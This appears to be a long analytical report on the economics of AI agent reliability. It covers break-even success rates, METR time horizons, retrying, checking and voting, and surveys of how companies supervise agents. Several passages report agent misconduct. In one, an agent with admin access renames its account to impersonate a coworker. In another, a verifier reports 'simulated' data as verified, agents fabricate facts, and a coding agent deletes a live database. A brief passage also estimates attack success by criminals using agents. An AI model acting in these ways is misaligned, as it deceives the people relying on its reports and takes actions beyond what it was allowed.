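The break-even rate also determines which time horizon matters. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours, which is the usual five times its 80% horizon. On METR's logistic curve, its 20% horizon is 25 hours, its 94% horizon is less than a quarter of an hour, and its 99.4% horizon is less than a minute. The 50% horizon is therefore too short for the fully checked task and far too long for the others. The 25-hour figure is uncertain, because Ord's constant-hazard curve would give less than 12 hours.

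Giving the agent shorter tasks doesn't necessarily help. Suppose people cost $100 an hour, nobody checks the work and every error costs $10,000. For a one-hour task, the tolerable failure rate is 1% and this agent's predicted rate is 20%, which is 20 times as high. For a six-minute task, the tolerable rate is 0.1% and the predicted rate is 3.3%, or 33 times as high. Whenever the slope is below 1, shortening a task reduces the predicted failure rate proportionally less than it reduces the value of the work, so it helps only if the possible loss shrinks too.

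### What the formula leaves out

*GDPval* (2025), the paper on OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, uses the same formula, assuming a reviewer catches every error. On its 220 public tasks, an expert's work cost $361 on average and reviewing the model's work cost $86, so the break-even rate is about 24%. GPT-4o produced better work than the expert 12.5% of the time, so trying it first raised the average cost. GPT-5 produced better work 39% of the time, and trying it first cut the average cost by about 15%.

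That 39% understates how often GPT-5's work was usable, because experts most often rated its losing work as acceptable but worse than the human version. They rated about 3% of the losing work, or just under 2% of everything GPT-5 produced, as catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. If reviewers missed half of those cases, an average loss of about $6,000 per missed case would cancel the savings. The savings calculation ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

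**Human error.** The formula assumes that people always do the task correctly. If they made an undetected error in 2% of tasks, the required success rates in the example would fall from 94% to 90% and from 99.4% to 95.5%. Allowing for human error matters most where mistakes are expensive, because matching a perfect human is hardest in those jobs.

A failed attempt also delays the job. In GDPval, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's version. If the model fails, the job therefore takes about a quarter longer than if the expert had done it from the start. When there is a deadline, that delay could matter more than the extra cost.

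**Tired or trusting reviewers.** The chance of catching an error depends on how hard the reviewer looks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who keeps checking until the expected benefit of more checking no longer justifies the effort. In this model, a better AI speeds up the work, but the share of work with a missed error stays the same because the reviewer checks less when there are fewer errors. This holds until the AI is so accurate that checking isn't worthwhile at all.

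In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if at least 0.85% of the AI's drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, somebody would first have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer trusts the AI too much. An AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test used a single model with explicit instructions about costs, so the result may not carry over to people.

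Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants used AI on a task it handled badly. They finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may not have cared enough about an experimental task to check the AI's answers.

### Proofs and code

Mathematics with formal proofs comes closest to the case in which every error is caught. A mathematician or an agent writes the proof in a formal language, and a program verifies each step. Checking costs almost nothing, and a failed attempt wastes only the agent's fee. The $20 agent breaks even at a 5% success rate on a proof worth $400 of a mathematician's time, and at 0.2% on one worth $10,000.

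The program checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematician intended, and that work counts toward *c*. Informal proofs need a full human check. OpenAI's October release included both kinds, so the break-even rate differed between manuscripts.

Code has a weaker but still unusually good check. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems. They found that coding was a rare case in which work could be checked quickly, by compiling the program and running tests. Most of the other agents had no fast automatic check.

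METR found that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed tests, so tests alone don't catch everything. But if a maintainer also reviews the code, most errors only have to be corrected. The break-even success rate is then closer to 20% than to 80%, and OpenAI's agents exceeded 20% even on tasks of four to eight hours.

However, the check has to happen before the harm. A reviewer can reject a bad code change, but not a database deletion that has already happened, as in the Replit case. The same coding agent can therefore need a 20% success rate when it proposes changes and well over 99% when it acts directly on a live system.

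### Customer service at volume

A customer request costs little to handle, so a company can't afford to have a person check every answer. Suppose a human reply costs $5, an agent's costs 50 cents, and half of the customers who get a bad answer ask for a person, which costs another $5. If each bad answer to the other half costs $50 in wrong refunds and lost business, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 84%. If it costs $10, the break-even rate is 40%. GPT-4o's 61% success rate on the retail tasks in τ-bench would have been enough only in the second case.

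Customers also catch some errors more easily than others. A traveller will probably notice a booking for the wrong day, but someone who asks a legal question often can't tell when the answer is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. For legal questions, *d* is close to zero and the loss can be large.

High volume doesn't change the break-even rate, but it makes rare failures routine. At 99% success, a service that handles 10,000 requests a day gets 100 wrong every day. If the agent misunderstands a refund policy, the mistake can also affect every customer with the same question. But high volume makes success easy to measure, because a company can get a usable estimate of the agent's error rate by checking a random sample of several hundred conversations each week.

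Pan and colleagues found that teams with customer-facing agents limited the agents to particular documents and fixed sequences of actions, and required human approval at critical steps.

### Prescriptions, payments and driving

Automating a medical decision can save a little when the decision is right and lose a lot when it is wrong. In Utah, an AI service run by Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for $4 each since January 2026. It covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injectables, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Under the pilot's rules, doctors review the first 250 requests in each class of medicine before Doctronic sends them to a pharmacy, and review the next 1,000 after it has sent them. After that, the system works alone, except for cases it passes to a clinician.

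TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the state's published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctors wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

Many of the renewals in this 9% might have done no harm, but the doctors relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem the AI never asked about. Suppose a doctor's renewal costs $40 and an unchecked AI renewal saves $36 of that. If all of the 9% were errors, the AI would save money only if the average error cost less than $400. If 1% of renewals were errors, the limit would be $3,600.

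The review rule can be tested in the same way. If doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident that the serious-error rate was below 1.2%. If they found none in 1,250, they could be equally confident that it was below 0.24%. But if a serious error costs $100,000, the break-even rate is 0.036%, and it would take about 8,300 renewals without a serious error to show that the AI's rate was below that. The pilot's review periods are therefore too short to prove that a system is safe enough for high-stakes renewals, although they could reveal a bad one.

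The AI also passed 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. Unnecessary referrals are safe, but they reduce the savings. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received between January and September. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors, but that doesn't save doctors time on requests the AI doesn't complete. The formula, however, doesn't account for patients who can't get to a doctor and might otherwise get no medicine at all.

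In finance, errors can take a long time to surface. Pan and colleagues describe an agent for insurance approvals whose mistakes showed up only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. One faulty rule can also affect thousands of decisions before anyone notices, whereas the formula treats each error as separate. The law firm Burges Salmon reports a similar warning from a global survey of AI in finance, that errors in automated decisions become harder to detect and may spread.

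British financial firms were cautious in 2024. According to The Stack, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions and that most models were in functions with little effect on the business. Those figures cover all kinds of AI, including methods much older than agents. More recently, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. "Autonomy" could mean anything from sorting documents to making payments, so the two surveys don't show how much riskier the work has become.

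A self-driving car has to act on each decision immediately, so no one can check it first. If a car made one safety-relevant decision per second and got 99.99% of them right, it would make a mistake about every 2.8 hours. Most mistakes wouldn't cause a crash, but that success rate would be too low for driving, even though it would be excellent for office work.

Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, so engineers have to rely on other evidence, such as backup systems and analysis of how each part can fail. A few hundred test tasks could not show that an agent meets such a standard.

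### How companies limit their agents

Companies can also change the other terms in the formula instead of waiting for a higher success rate. Some teams in Pan and colleagues' study made agents read-only or tested the agents' changes in an isolated copy of the system, which reduces the loss from an error. One incident-response agent, for example, could write bug reports for engineers but couldn't change anything itself. Other teams had an AI model score each answer, and experts then checked the doubtful ones and a sample of the rest, which costs less than having them check everything.

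The teams also kept the work short. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People helped evaluate the output of 74%. Only 60 respondents answered the question about steps, and 31 answered the one about evaluation. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks, and the data are from 2025. The results are better evidence of how careful teams made agents usable than of how common each practice is now.

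Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. If every action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action, although such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

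People were involved in 67% of actions on complex tasks and 87% on the simplest ones, even though agents fail more often on harder work. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. In Claude Code, its coding agent, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them had replaced approval with monitoring.

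Surveys of managers differ on how much freedom agents have. EY (2026), a consulting and accounting firm, surveyed 1,754 leaders of organisations that use agents and found that 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives and found that only 10% let agents make decisions in several business functions without human approval, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*. Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions, because an organisation that lets an agent approve one kind of purchase could count towards the 41% but not the 10%.

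Many companies probably couldn't calculate a break-even rate for their own agents. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports a survey of IT operations in which 77% said their organisation hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval, and 51% lacked enough oversight of their agents' performance and reliability. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that 45% of 3,600 business decision-makers surveyed believed their people used AI output without checking it. A company in that position may have assumed a *d* of 90% when the real value is much lower.

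EY's survey comes closest to measuring how often companies catch errors in time. Among organisations that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of those with monitoring, detection and recovery for most of their agents had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. But these figures are self-reported by leaders and count organisations rather than errors, so they can't be used as a value for *d*. Only 6% of organisations had all three controls.

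### Is 50% too low a bar?

In May 2026, after METR had published its figure for Claude Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized METR's 50% threshold in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He called it arbitrary and wrote that "a graph that demands only 50% success does not address reliable performance". He argued that Mythos Preview seemed to have outgrown METR's tasks only because the threshold was so low, and that the same tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success.

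Marcus's criticism of the 50% success rate is right for work that goes straight to a customer or a bank account. He is also right that METR's tasks were still long enough to measure Mythos Preview at 80%. But his criticism doesn't always hold for work that somebody checks. A 50% success rate can be more than enough in areas such as coding and mathematics, where programs can verify results and where Marcus accepts that current techniques probably work best.

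METR puts the required success rate at 98% or more for some critical tasks that are hard to verify. In the $400 example with half of the errors caught, an agent with a 98% success rate breaks even when a missed error costs about $31,600. With no checking, it breaks even when an error costs $19,000, almost 50 times the cost of the work.

An 80% standard wouldn't suit every job either. In the same example, with half of the errors caught, the job requires a 50% success rate when a missed error costs $880 and an 80% success rate when it costs $2,800. An agent that just meets an 80% standard would be far more reliable than necessary for checked code but far too unreliable for unchecked payments.

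### When one success is enough

An agent with a success rate far below 50% can still be useful in a search for something new, because one success can be worth the cost of many failures. If an agent has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of proving it at least once in 50 attempts. At $20 each, those attempts cost $1,000.

Real attempts are less independent than that, since METR's agents tend to fail at the same tasks every time. The search also needs a check that rarely approves wrong answers. Suppose 1% of the drug candidates an agent proposes would work, and a laboratory test approves all of those and 1% of the rest. Only about half of the approved candidates would work. A proof checker approves almost no false proofs, so a low success rate does much less harm in mathematics than in drug discovery.

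Low success rates also matter for estimating what a criminal could do with an agent. If an agent could break into 1% of the companies it attacked, someone who used it on 1,000 companies would get into about ten. The failures might cost the attacker little more than the agent's fees, and other people would bear most of the damage. A developer who looked only at tasks the agent completes half the time could underestimate the danger.

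Failed attempts hinder an attacker more when they can raise an alarm. If each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker shut out permanently, an agent with a 5% success rate gets in before being shut out about 34% of the time, and an agent with a 50% success rate about 91% of the time. The right threshold for a safety test therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker could make before someone stopped them.

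Thresholds well below 50% are as hard to measure as those well above it. On METR's curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours and a horizon ratio of five has a 5% horizon of about 150 hours. That is at least five times as long as the longest task in METR's suite.

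## Can checking, retrying and splitting tasks raise reliability?

An agent that succeeds half the time can still deliver work that is correct much more than half the time, as long as something catches its failures. A company can let the agent try again, check its results, or split the task into smaller pieces. Each approach needs a checker (a test program, another AI model or a person) that accepts or rejects the work.

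### Trying again

If the checker never makes a mistake and attempts are independent, an agent with a 50% success rate has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of succeeding at least once in three tries. An agent needs only a 41.5% success rate per attempt to reach 80% in three tries. On METR's logistic curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour succeeds 41.5% of the time on tasks of about seven and a half hours, so two extra tries would raise its 80% horizon from one hour to about seven and a half.

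But if the agent always fails the same half of its tasks, its success rate is still 50% after three tries. Real agents are somewhere in between, since data from METR and from Rabanser and colleagues show that failures cluster on particular tasks. For example, an agent might always solve a third of its tasks, never solve another third, and solve the rest half the time. Three tries would raise its success rate from 50% to 62.5%, and no number of tries could raise it above 67%.

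Agents can solve some tasks, but only on a small share of attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) collected 10,000 answers to each problem in two sets of maths questions. For many problems, some answers were correct, but they were uncommon. Choosing the most frequent answer usually fails in such cases, so extra attempts help only if a checker can recognise the rare correct one.

Retrying also assumes that a failed attempt leaves nothing behind. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. A second attempt would start with the account still renamed.

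### Checking with an imperfect checker

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If an agent is right half the time, the checker accepts 55 of every 100 attempts, and 50 of those are right. Accepted work is therefore 91% right, at the price of rejecting 45% of attempts. In general, with a success rate of *p*, a checker that accepts a share *r* of correct answers and a share *w* of wrong ones gives

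share of accepted work that is right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)w)

The same checker gives a much weaker guarantee when the agent succeeds less often, as it does on longer tasks:

| Agent's success rate | Attempts accepted | Accepted work that is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 98% |
| 50% | 55% | 91% |
| 20% | 28% | 71% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 34% |

If a checker accepts a share *r* of right answers and a share *w* of wrong ones, it multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by *r*/*w*, which is 10 here. Going from 50% to 99% reliability requires multiplying the odds by 99, so the checker could accept at most about 1% of wrong answers.

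Retrying until this checker accepts something doesn't make the accepted work any better, and it can make it worse. The next table uses the agent that never solves a third of its tasks. The agent tries again only after a rejection, and the percentages are shares of all tasks:

| Attempt | Accepted and right | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 5% |
| Second | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| Third | 3.4% | 3.0% |
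| Fourth | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Allowing three tries raises the share of tasks done correctly from 50% to 61%, but also raises the share with an accepted wrong answer from 5% to 12%. From the fourth try on, a newly accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. By then, the agent can't do most of the remaining tasks, and each further try is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They had models write short programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong more often when weaker models wrote them, so many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of tries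 was often below ten, even with free computation, and it could be zero if the penalty exceeded the benefit of a correct program. The models are old, but the ceiling on what retrying can achieve depends on how many wrong answers the checker accepts, however much computation is used.

### How well tests and reviewers catch errors

Tests miss many problems, so maintainers rejected about half of the agent-written code that had passed them. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written what. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

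The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. The figure of about half includes METR's adjustment for this. The comparison is still unfair to the agents, because they could not revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better.

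Human review is a noisy check too, since reviewers approved 68% of work that had already met the standard. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, notes that even experts disagree about design and maintainability. Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that tests from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm one specific change. METR checked 27 issues for this problem and found a wrongly rejected solution on only one. Retrying won't help if a test requires a detail that isn't in the instructions.

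AI reviewers have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 1,000 changes to open-source software, each with a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. The models reviewed the changes without being told that there was a bug. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. If half of an agent's work were correct, and a checker rejected 71.9% of the faulty work and none of the correct work, 78% of the accepted work would be correct.

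The reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. On 800 changes from one company's private code, their performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. A company that relied on the public score would expect too much of an AI reviewer.

Yang and colleagues took half of the open-source bugs in their benchmark from human reviews and half from problems that people found after accepting the change, so the 50% catch rate they report for human reviewers alone follows from that design. Opus 5 found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they had missed. Together, people and the AI would have caught 82% of all the open-source bugs. The lower rate on missed bugs suggests that the bugs people overlook are also harder for AI, so multiplying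 the two miss rates would underestimate how many bugs the combination misses.

Even the 82% figure depends on people reviewing as carefully with an AI's comments as they did without them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews changed which parts of the code expert developers focused on. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

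The detection rates also don't show how many comments were false alarms. An AI reviewer that objected to everything would catch every bug but would be useless. *CR-Bench-v2* therefore measures both whether a reviewer found the known defect and what share of its comments developers could act on.

### Splitting a task

If a task has a 25% chance of success and each of its halves has a 50% chance, doing the halves one after the other still gives 25%. Splitting helps when something catches mistakes at the joins, because the agent then has to repeat only one piece. With a perfect checker and independent attempts, the gain is large:

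| Method | Chance of finishing correctly | Average work done, in full task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the whole task | 25% | 1 |
| Up to three attempts at the whole task | 58% | 2.3 |
| Two halves, up to three attempts each | 77% | 1.6 |
| Four quarters, up to three attempts each | 90% | 1.3 |

Four checked quarters are both more reliable than three attempts at the whole task and cheaper to run.

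### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task as finely as possible in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually failed beyond five or six disks when a single model had to write out the whole solution.

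MAKER gave each move to a separate agent. The agent received the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking for answers to the same step until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, because those faults often accompanied confused reasoning. The system used a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, and completed the run without errors.

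The arithmetic of voting explains how this is possible. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, there is only one competing wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the vote picks the right answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

An agent that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has almost no chance of completing a million moves without an error. If it answers each move repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes, its chance of completing the puzzle rises to about 99.9%. An agent that is right only 99% of the time has a 34% chance with a lead of three and a 99% chance with a lead of four, so the lead needs to grow only slowly as the task gets longer. A lead of three requires at least three answers per move, or more than three million calls to the model.

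Voting fails if the agents keep making the same mistake. On one move, MAKER needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg. The right answer won, but if the model had given it 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a three-vote lead would have picked the right answer only 23% of the time. Requiring a larger lead would have made the right answer even less likely to win, and one such step among a million is enough to ruin the run.

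At two seconds a move, a person would need about 580 hours for this puzzle, but it isn't comparable to a three- or four-month project because each move has exactly one right answer under the given strategy, and a short description covers everything an agent needs to know. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested how well models carry out a plan and left finding a plan for later work. In a preliminary experiment, agents did divide up a problem themselves, multiplying five-digit numbers without error. But multiplication also has a single right answer, so agents can compare their results exactly.

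By contrast, two correct computer programs rarely match line for line, and two sensible research plans may have little in common. Another model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but it would also make mistakes. In a debugging task, the agent also has to work out what the steps are. If its first diagnosis is wrong, it can carry out every later step correctly and still fail.

### Which safeguards reach the errors in long runs

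Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. In 40 of them, the most common case, the first fault was a bad decision by an agent that had enough information to choose well. In another 25, an agent made up a fact or a result. These mistakes often stayed in the plan or the agent's notes, where a test of the final output may not reveal them.

Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. In one run, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

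Wang and colleagues had an AI model judge which safeguards could have observed and reached each error. A run can count towards several:

| Safeguard | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Task limits and success conditions fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
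| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Resetting the agent to just before its mistake would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after a reset. This is another reason to expect retries to help less than they would if attempts were independent, unless the next attempt starts with a corrected plan.

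These percentages are judgments about old transcripts, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. All the runs had failed, so the data can't show how often an independent judge would have stopped a run that was going well. Still, the first fault usually came early, so reviewing the plan and its factual assumptions roughly a fifth of the way through could prevent most of the wasted work in a bad run.

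### When the cost removes the saving

Another attempt is worth its cost only if its chance of success is above the break-even rate. For the $400 task with a $20 attempt, a $60 check and no missed errors, that rate is 20%. An agent with independent attempts still has a 50% chance after a failure, so it should try again. The agent that never solves a third of its tasks has only a 17% chance on its second attempt, because a task it has just failed is more likely to be one of those. The company should give that agent's task to a person after one failure. If the check is automatic, free and perfect, the break-even rate drops to 5%, and up to four attempts by that agent are worthwhile.

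Splitting saves money only if checking a piece is cheaper than checking the whole. Suppose the $400 task has a 25% chance of success in one go. The company splits it into four equal parts, and a person redoes the whole task if any part fails three times. If attempting and checking each part costs a quarter as much as for the whole task, the average cost is about $145. But if the reviewer has to understand the entire project before judging any part, each check may still cost $60. The average cost then rises to about $384, which removes almost all of the saving.

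Extra computation often costs less than the time people spend checking the output. For AI code review, Yang and colleagues found that a prompt encouraging more exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% for 10% more, while using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. But an Opus 5 review cost $2.97, and even five times that pays for only about nine minutes of a person's time at $100 an hour. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review. If a developer needs two minutes to assess each one, reading the review costs $20, nearly seven times as much as producing it.

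The same calculation should include the time people spend watching and helping an agent. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier data needed such help. Suppose the $400 task takes a person four hours. If the agent succeeds half the time, using it no longer saves money once each attempt requires an hour and 48 minutes of watching, helping and checking. At a 20% success rate, the limit is 36 minutes.

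## Is the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons closing?

The 80% horizon is growing about as fast as the 50% horizon, and recent estimates have both doubling roughly every four months. Agents can therefore do increasingly long tasks at 80% success. The 50% horizon was about five times as long as the 80% horizon for most models until late 2025, but that ratio hasn't clearly fallen.

### What equal growth looks like

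Suppose the best agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, and both double every four months:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 5 |
| After 4 months | 10 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours | 5 |
| After 8 months | 20 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours | 5 |
| After 12 months | 40 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours | 5 |

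The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons grows eightfold in a year when measured in hours, but the two trends are parallel lines on METR's chart, which has a logarithmic scale.

For someone planning work, the more useful number may be how long it takes until a new agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that today's best agent completes half the time. With a doubling time of *D* and a horizon ratio of *R*, that wait is

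wait = D × log₂(R)

The 80% horizon has to grow fivefold to match today's 50% horizon. That takes 2.32 doublings, or about nine months at four months per doubling. If the ratio were ten, the wait would be about 13 months. With a ratio of five and METR's original seven-month doubling time, it would be about 16 months. Faster growth therefore shortens the wait even if the ratio stays the same.

METR's figures allow a rough check of the formula. Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, close to the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a year earlier. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about three hours, which is between the 50% horizons of o3 (121 minutes) and GPT-5 (214 minutes) on version 1.1 of METR's suite. OpenAI released those models in April and August 2025, and METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, so the 80% horizon trailed the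 50% horizon by between seven and 11 months. Both lags are about what the formula predicts, but two cases can't establish that the lag is getting shorter.

The wait also avoids one weakness of the horizons. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, both horizons would be too, but the wait would stay the same because it compares two models on tasks of the same recorded length.

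### Doubling times at each threshold

In its original paper, METR found almost identical doubling times for the two horizons, 212 days at 50% and 213 at 80%. If those rates had held for six years, the ratio between the horizons would have changed by only about 3%. But a single trend fitted to six years of models can hide a change among the newest ones.

Growth in the 50% horizon has sped up since then. Using version 1.1, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. It published no matching figures for the 80% horizon, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.2 months.

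Faisal reports, from METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, that the length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. This newer figure again comes without a success rate. METR's headline trend is for the 50% horizon, so it probably refers to that, and it isn't evidence of growth at 80%.

The doubling times of 3.6 months for the 50% horizon and 4.2 months for the 80% horizon are weak evidence that the gap is widening, because they come from different task sets and different periods. If they were comparable, a ratio of five between the two horizons would become seven within a year. But changing the tasks alone can move a growth rate by more than the difference between these two estimates. When METR switched to version 1.1, its doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

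Even on one suite, the growth rates are too imprecise for a comparison to show whether the gap is closing. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. If one horizon doubled every 107 days and the other every 161, the ratio between them would more than double, or more than halve, in a year. A much smaller difference would reduce the ratio from five to four in a year, with the 80% horizon doubling every 3.6 months and the 50% horizon every four.

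Errors in the human times affect growth rates less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis took people's failed attempts into account, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

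ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR tended to give its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than they appear to have. That would change the doubling times at both thresholds and the ratio, but not the wait.

### Has the ratio moved?

The two horizons seemed to come apart with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and the ratio was larger still for Opus 4.6.

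Readers noticed the split in a LessWrong discussion of *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post about the faster growth at 50%. One commenter wrote that progress at 80% had returned to its earlier, slower rate after o3. Another called this a big break in the trend, since the two horizons had previously risen together. A third pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay almost exactly on a straight line through the o3 and GPT-5.2 values.

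The published pairs bear the commenters out, but only up to Opus 4.6:

| Period | Doubling time at 50% | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original paper | 7 months | 7 months |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.1 months | 6 months |
| o3 to Claude Mythos Preview | at most 3.3 months | about 3.5 months |

The last two rows are calculated from only the first and last model in each period. Adding one model cuts the doubling time at 80% from six months to about three and a half and removes most of the difference between the columns. The calculations also mix suites, because o3's figures come from the original suite. With o3's 50% horizon from version 1.1, the 3.1 months becomes 3.5.

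Another suggestion in the discussion was that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons. A participant linked to a post in which Kinniment, who works at METR, made a similar point about Opus 4.6 and other recent models. METR's later checks support this explanation for Opus 4.6, since the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons fell in every alternative analysis.

The ratio for Mythos Preview is even less certain. Dividing each end of the confidence interval for its 50% horizon (8.5 to 55 hours) by its 80% horizon gives ratios from 2.7 to nearly 18, a range that includes every ratio in METR's published pairs. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, since an unlucky selection of tasks would lower both horizons. Even so, the change from about five to nearly 14 and back to "at least five" is too small to show that anything about the agents changed.

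Nguyen and Fithian give a more direct reason to doubt that the gap is closing. They confirmed METR's finding that a common slope for all models, which implies a constant ratio, predicts results on held-out tasks better than separate slopes. In their tests, the common slope did better on 11 of 12 measures. If the ratio varied a lot between models, separate slopes should have predicted better, so a constant ratio is the safer assumption for now.

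The nearly flat stretch found between two and 30 minutes could also change the ratio without any change in the agents' consistency. The ratio rises as the 50% horizon quickly crosses the stretch, then falls when the 80% horizon crosses it later. The best published 80% horizons of 2025 were between 20 and 32 minutes, near the upper end of the stretch, where the rapid gains end. That may be part of why they seemed to stall.

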